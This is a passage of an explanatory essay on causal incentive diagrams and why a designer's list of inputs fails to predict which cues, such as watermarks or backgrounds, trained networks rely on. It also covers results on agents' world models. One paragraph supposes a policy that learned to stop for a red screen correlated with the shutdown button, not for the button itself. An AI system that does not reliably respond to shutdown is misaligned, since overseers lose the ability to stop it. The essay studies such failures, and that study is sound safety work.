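In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades. Gender is assumed to have no effect on grades, so its link to the prediction is removed from the diagram. The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the diagram permits a response incentive on race (the best predictions may change with race), although nobody gave the system that variable. Withholding the high school removes this path.

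### What a missing path does not rule out

When no path remains, the proof constructs one optimal policy that ignores the variable, but other optimal policies may still respond to it. For example, if some photographs are so blurred that both labels are equally likely, a classifier could choose between them using a watermark unrelated to the label, without performing any worse.

The theorem also doesn't cover what a network learns from a limited set of examples. Suppose there are 100 training pictures and 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no features, each of which matches the label half the time in the long run. By chance alone, the best feature can be expected to match the label in about 66 pictures. A network that uses it will be more accurate on the training pictures but not on new ones.

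### A shape and a watermark

A small example shows how far a trained network can depart from the diagram. A network guesses which of two equally common labels a picture has, with utility 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. It observes a shape S, which is the intended cue, and a watermark W. In the diagram, arrows run from the label to both cues, information links run from both cues to the guess, and the label and the guess determine the utility. Errors in the two cues are independent given the label.

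| How often each cue is right | Accuracy if the network follows the shape | Accuracy if it follows the watermark | Material cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 100%, watermark 100% | 100% | 100% | Neither |
| Shape 95%, watermark 90% | 95% | 90% | Shape |
| Shape 95%, watermark 99% | 95% | 99% | Watermark |

The arrows are the same in all three rows, and by the graphical test both cues are requisite in each. Only the probabilities differ.

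When the shape and the watermark both predict the label perfectly, a designer could remove either one from the network's inputs without lowering the best possible score, so neither cue is material. Neither cue has a response incentive, because one optimal policy follows only the shape and another follows only the watermark. The label does have a response incentive, because changing it changes both cues and therefore the guess of every optimal policy. The cues never disagree in training, so the network's guesses for cases where they disagree don't affect its training score. The cues can disagree in two ways, with two possible guesses for each, so four different rules all score perfectly in training.

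*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) shows that, for classifiers trained on data from several sources, no algorithm can tell the unintended features from the intended ones if a straight boundary through the unintended features separates the labels in every source. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity in language models. If the training reward covers only correctness, and a model can answer correctly with or without following some desired constraint, both ways of answering may be optimal.

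If the shape is right 95% of the time and the watermark 90%, then out of 1,000 pictures, on average, both cues are right in 855, only the shape in 95, only the watermark in 45, and neither in 5. When the cues disagree, the shape is right more often, in 95 pictures against 45, so the only optimal policy is to follow the shape and ignore the watermark. But a network that follows the watermark scores only five percentage points lower, and a developer who saw a score of 90% would have no particular reason to suspect a shortcut.

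Whether the watermark matters also depends on the designer's choice of utility. Using it doesn't improve accuracy, but it can lower cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which also depends on the network's confidence. A network that uses only the shape does best by being 95% confident every time. One that uses both cues can be 99.4% confident when they agree and 68% confident when they don't, which lowers the average loss from 0.199 to 0.119.

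Real networks can use a weaker cue even when the intended one is perfect. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) trained linear classifiers to tell the first five handwritten digits from the last five. They processed the images so that the digit alone could perfectly separate the classes, then added a number representing a background colour. At test time, they reversed the colour's relationship to the label. Accuracy fell further the more often the colour had matched the label in training. They trace this to a geometric and a statistical imbalance that the correlation creates in the data, and show that these linear classifiers ignore the colour when neither is present. They also found effects of both imbalances in deeper networks.

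When the watermark is right 99% of the time, the only optimal policy follows it, and the shape is immaterial. A network that used the shape as intended would score four points lower. If the designer thinks the watermark has nothing to do with the label and draws no arrow between them, the watermark is nonrequisite in that diagram. Its information link is removed, which leaves no path from the watermark to the guess, so the designer concludes that there is no response incentive on the watermark. The theorem is correct for the diagram as drawn, but the diagram omits the relationship between watermark and label that makes following the watermark optimal in the real data.

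### From a list to a network's behaviour

A designer who treats the list of observations as an account of what a network's decisions depend on is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The list contains everything that reaches the network.
2. Whatever the designer marks as irrelevant carries no information about the right answer.
3. A trained network responds only to what carries information, and to everything that matters.

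Everitt and colleagues don't make this argument. Their theorems concern optimal policies in correctly drawn diagrams, and they state that using the theorems requires knowing the causal relationships. But a designer needs all three premises to draw conclusions about a trained network from the list, and each premise is false in some documented cases.

### Whether the list is complete

Chest X-rays contained clues to which hospital took them, photographs contained traces of the camera, networks could predict patients' race from medical scans, and evolved circuits used physical effects that were not in any wiring diagram. In each case, the system received information that was not on the designer's list of observations.

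The diagrams can help somewhat by showing which variables have value of information, meaning that adding an information link from them would raise the best achievable utility. In the university example, race has value of information once the designer has withheld the high school, because it would then help to predict grades. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system can gain access to a sensitive variable through unanticipated correlations between that variable and the system's observations, and they suggest using the analysis to spot such problems early. The 2019 paper compares an agent that observes more than its diagram shows to a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

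A designer can write a second list, of variables that the network would use if the input revealed them. For the pneumonia networks, the hospital would have been near the top, since the diagnosis was far more common at one hospital than at the other. The designer can then train another network to predict each of these variables from the input, as Zech and colleagues did for the hospital. This test covers only the variables the designer thought to list, and a successful prediction shows only that the input contains the information, not that the original network uses it. According to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, it is still an open problem to determine when a system has an incentive to use an observation as a proxy for something else.

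### Whether the irrelevant variables are uninformative

Copyright tags have nothing to do with horses in general, but a designer who assumed the same of the PASCAL collection would have been wrong, because the photographer, or whoever supplied the pictures, influenced both the subject and the tag. The same goes for the watermark on the cartons, the robot's camera angle and the end of the level in CoinRun. What training rewards depends on the causal relationships in the training data, but a designer is likely to draw a causal diagram of the world in which the network will be used.

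This premise is the easiest to test. If a network trained on only the supposedly irrelevant variable does better than chance, an arrow is missing. Song and colleagues in effect ran this test on the timer display in *Sonic*, and Xiao and colleagues on the backgrounds of photographs. Both found the variable informative.

A variable that predicts no better than chance on its own may still be relevant, because it may be informative in combination with another. This is true of the shop's lighting and of the two XOR values in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model.

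The test also requires a separate variable to train on, so nobody could have run it on the horse tags before noticing them.

### Whether networks respond to what matters

The first half of the third premise, that networks respond only to what carries information, is false of some language models that judge pairs of answers. If a developer puts the answers in random order, their positions carry no information about quality, yet these models sometimes change their verdict when the order changes. Position may have been informative somewhere in their training data, but a developer who lists the input as "two answers" would still be wrong about what the verdict depends on, because it also depends on the order of the answers.

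Many networks also rely on informative cues more than an optimal classifier would, as Hermann and colleagues' networks did with the background in Waterbirds.

Trusting such a list also assumes that networks respond to everything that matters. Some robot policies ignored their instructions, which any reasonable list of observations would include. This is what one would expect from the example with two perfect cues. When each task has its own camera angle in training, the image already identifies the task, so the instruction adds no information. The instruction mattered only because the designers expected to give the robot new combinations of scene and instruction.

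Some unused observations were not redundant in training. Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent passed up apples, although apples had earned it rewards in training. The same failure arises in a third way in de Haan and colleagues' brake light example, where one cue is so good that the network makes little use of the road.

The risk is greatest for inputs that designers add for safety. Everitt and colleagues give the shutdown button as an example of a variable that an AI system should have an incentive to respond to. Suppose the screen went red in every training run where someone pressed the button. A policy that stopped for the red screen would do as well in training as one that stopped for the button, so the arrow from the button to the decision would be no evidence that pressing the button alone stops the system.

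### A single node called "pixels"

A designer could avoid leaving anything out by drawing one node for the whole input, such as "pixels" for an image classifier or "prompt" for a language model. The first premise then holds almost by definition, since the image classifier has no other input. But the diagram would show only that the pixels affect the decision, which is true of any working image classifier. The designer needs to know which patterns in the pixels affect it, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers.

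Listing the pixels separately doesn't help, because a cue such as grass or a watermark is a pattern across many of them. The designer can instead add the causes of the pixels, such as the animal, the background and the camera, each with an arrow into the pixel node. But the pixels are requisite, so their link to the decision stays, and everything that affects the image has a directed path to the decision. The graphical test then can't rule out a response incentive on any of these variables, even a background unrelated to the label.

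The test could rule out the background when shape and background had separate information links, but only because the designer had assumed that the network receives these two variables, already separated, and nothing else. The designer must therefore choose between one node that is complete but uninformative and several that are informative but may be incomplete. The example of the shape and the watermark has the same weakness, as do the theorems of Nagarajan and colleagues, who assume that the network receives the intended and unintended features as separate numbers. Some cues, such as the slight patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found networks could learn from, may have no good name to put on a node.

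### Diagrams describe incentives

A defender of the diagrams could reply that much of this criticism doesn't apply, because an incentive is a property of a task, not of a network. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a paper on personal AI assistants, calls the analysis "descriptive" because it derives an agent's incentives from a given graph. The Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members developed much of the theory, writes that an agent's incentives are "largely determined by its causal context". Everitt, Fox and colleagues list incentives among the forces that shape behaviour, along with computing limits, the learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment.

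The reply is correct, but the abstraction is still useful. *MONA* (2025), for example, compares two ways of training an agent by the instrumental control incentives they create. An agent can have such an incentive on a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. The paper proves that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent this incentive on all later states and rewards, while the proposed method limits it to the state and rewards of the current step. The proof gives designers a reason to prefer one method to the other without training a network.

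But anyone who gives this reply can no longer infer from the designer's list what the network relies on. The reply also doesn't establish how large an incentive is. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) notes that graphical criteria can show only whether an incentive is present, and that many of the behaviours people care about depend on its strength. In the example, responding to the watermark raised accuracy by four points when there was a real response incentive, and following it lowered accuracy by five points when it was immaterial. A cue's prominence or the network's starting values can easily outweigh differences of that size.

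The 2019 paper acknowledges that its assumption of perfect rationality is almost never realistic, but defends it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. That defense is reasonable for a variable with a large effect on the utility. It is weaker where several policies are optimal, because a perfectly rational agent trained with two perfect cues could follow either.

### Agents that adapt to change

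A stronger objection is that capable agents may have to learn which variables cause which. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that keeps choosing well after its environment changes. The changes include fixing any variable at some value, shifting it, adding noise, and random mixtures of these. Moving an object in a picture and masking one of the agent's inputs both count. They prove that if the agent's regret stays below δ under all such changes, one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's policy alone. The model covers the variables that influence the utility, including ones the agent never observes, and its errors disappear as δ goes to zero.

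The proof finds the point at which the agent switches actions. Suppose that action 1 is better than action 2 by an amount a after change A, and worse by an amount b after change B. If the agent faces A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q, it should switch actions where qa = (1 − q)b. If it switches at q = 0.25, then a must be three times b. Enough of these comparisons determine the probabilities in the causal model and which variables influence which. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well after such changes.

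Richens and Everitt's slides for the paper illustrate the point with a medical assistant trained on symptoms, treatments and diagnoses. People usually take painkillers when they feel ill, so taking painkillers is a good cue for disease. The cue fails for someone whose doctor has prescribed painkillers for recurring headaches. To advise this patient well, the assistant has to know that both disease and prescriptions lead people to take painkillers.

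According to the theorem, robustness implies causal knowledge. A network that fails a crossed test is not robust in the required sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. This is true of classifiers but not of game-playing agents or self-driving cars, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to them.

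Causal knowledge also doesn't stop an agent from using a shortcut. In the theorem, the agent is told which change has occurred. If the watermark is right 99% of the time, an ideal agent follows it but switches to the shape when told that someone has scrambled the watermarks. That agent passes every test in the theorem and still responds to the watermark in ordinary use. The designer needs to worry about a change that nobody tells the agent about and that it can't detect.

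Richens and Everitt conclude that training across many environments gives agents an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that they will. If the training data fit several causal models equally well, no agent can learn from the data which one is right. Carey adds that real systems don't always have such a model, because they can't respond well to every possible change. Carey also notes that when a system does have one, the knowledge may be spread over thousands or millions of internal values, where designers can't easily read it.

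A later result drops the requirement that the agent adapt to changed environments. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n steps, and fail at most a share δ more often than the best possible agent. From such an agent's policy one can recover the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

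√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A probability of 0.5 can be recovered to within 0.1 from an agent that is optimal on all goals of up to 51 steps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes.

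An agent's knowledge of how the world works does not determine what it will pursue. It could predict perfectly what happens when it touches a coin or a wall and still have learned to head for the wall.

Observers also cannot always work out an agent's model by watching its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works in its training population. The paper gives two causal models that both fit all the observations. When a second drug holds patients' blood pressure at one level, the first model predicts success rates of 20% and 80% for the two treatments, and the second model predicts 80% and 40%. The AI's choice would depend on which model it had learned, and observers could not tell which from its past behaviour.

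Bellot and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which an observer can rule out a decision. Their bound implies that ruling one out in this example would require patients with that blood pressure to make up more than half of the training population, but they made up 40%. The training data contain no pictures in which two perfect cues disagree, so an observer can't learn from a network's ordinary behaviour how it would classify them.

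### Wider data and better models

Another objection is that the problem shrinks as data become more varied. The example supports this up to a point. Suppose the watermark always matches the label in the original collection, and the developer adds pictures in which it is random. If the new pictures make up a share p of the total, the watermark is right in 1 − p/2 of cases. When p is 10%, it is right 95% of the time, no more often than the shape. When p is 20%, it is right 90% of the time, and the only optimal policy ignores it.

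A trained network may still follow the watermark at that point, with five points of accuracy at stake. But the training pressure is in the right direction, and a small amount of new data helped in some experiments, including those with the coin in CoinRun and the robot's two cameras.

Additional sources help only if they break the link between the unintended feature and the label. Web pictures, for example, contained the same watermarked cartons as ImageNet. Many sources can also be needed when there are many unintended features. In one setting analysed in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, the unintended features probably still separate the labels if the number of sources is less than half the number of dimensions of those features. With 100 dimensions, that means fewer than 50 sources.

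Newer models are less affected by some cues, including watermarks and, on questions that are easy for them, the order of answers. The designer's list is therefore more reliable for those cues, but not necessarily in general, because Marty and colleagues found that more data can also make a network switch from the intended cue to a more complicated unintended one.

### Masking a cue

Finally, a designer who distrusts a cue can mask it, which corresponds to deleting an information link in the diagram. If the mask hides the cue completely, the network can't respond to it. Covering the timer in *Sonic* improved the agents' results on new levels.

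Masking a cue that matters lowers held-out accuracy, the score developers usually look at. For example, hiding a watermark that predicts the label correctly 99% of the time reduces the best possible accuracy from 99% to 95%. A team that used this score to choose between the networks with and without the watermark would put the watermark back.

Some cues can't be masked without losing something the network needs, such as a car's speed, and others are spread across the whole input, as race is in X-rays. Masking can also shift a network's reliance to another shortcut, as correcting for the background did with the pictures of city and country cars. Similarly, in the university example, withholding the high school removes the path from race to the prediction but makes race more useful to the system, along with any remaining observation that reveals it, such as a postcode. After each removal, the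 designer has to redraw the diagram for the remaining inputs and run the crossed tests on a newly trained network.
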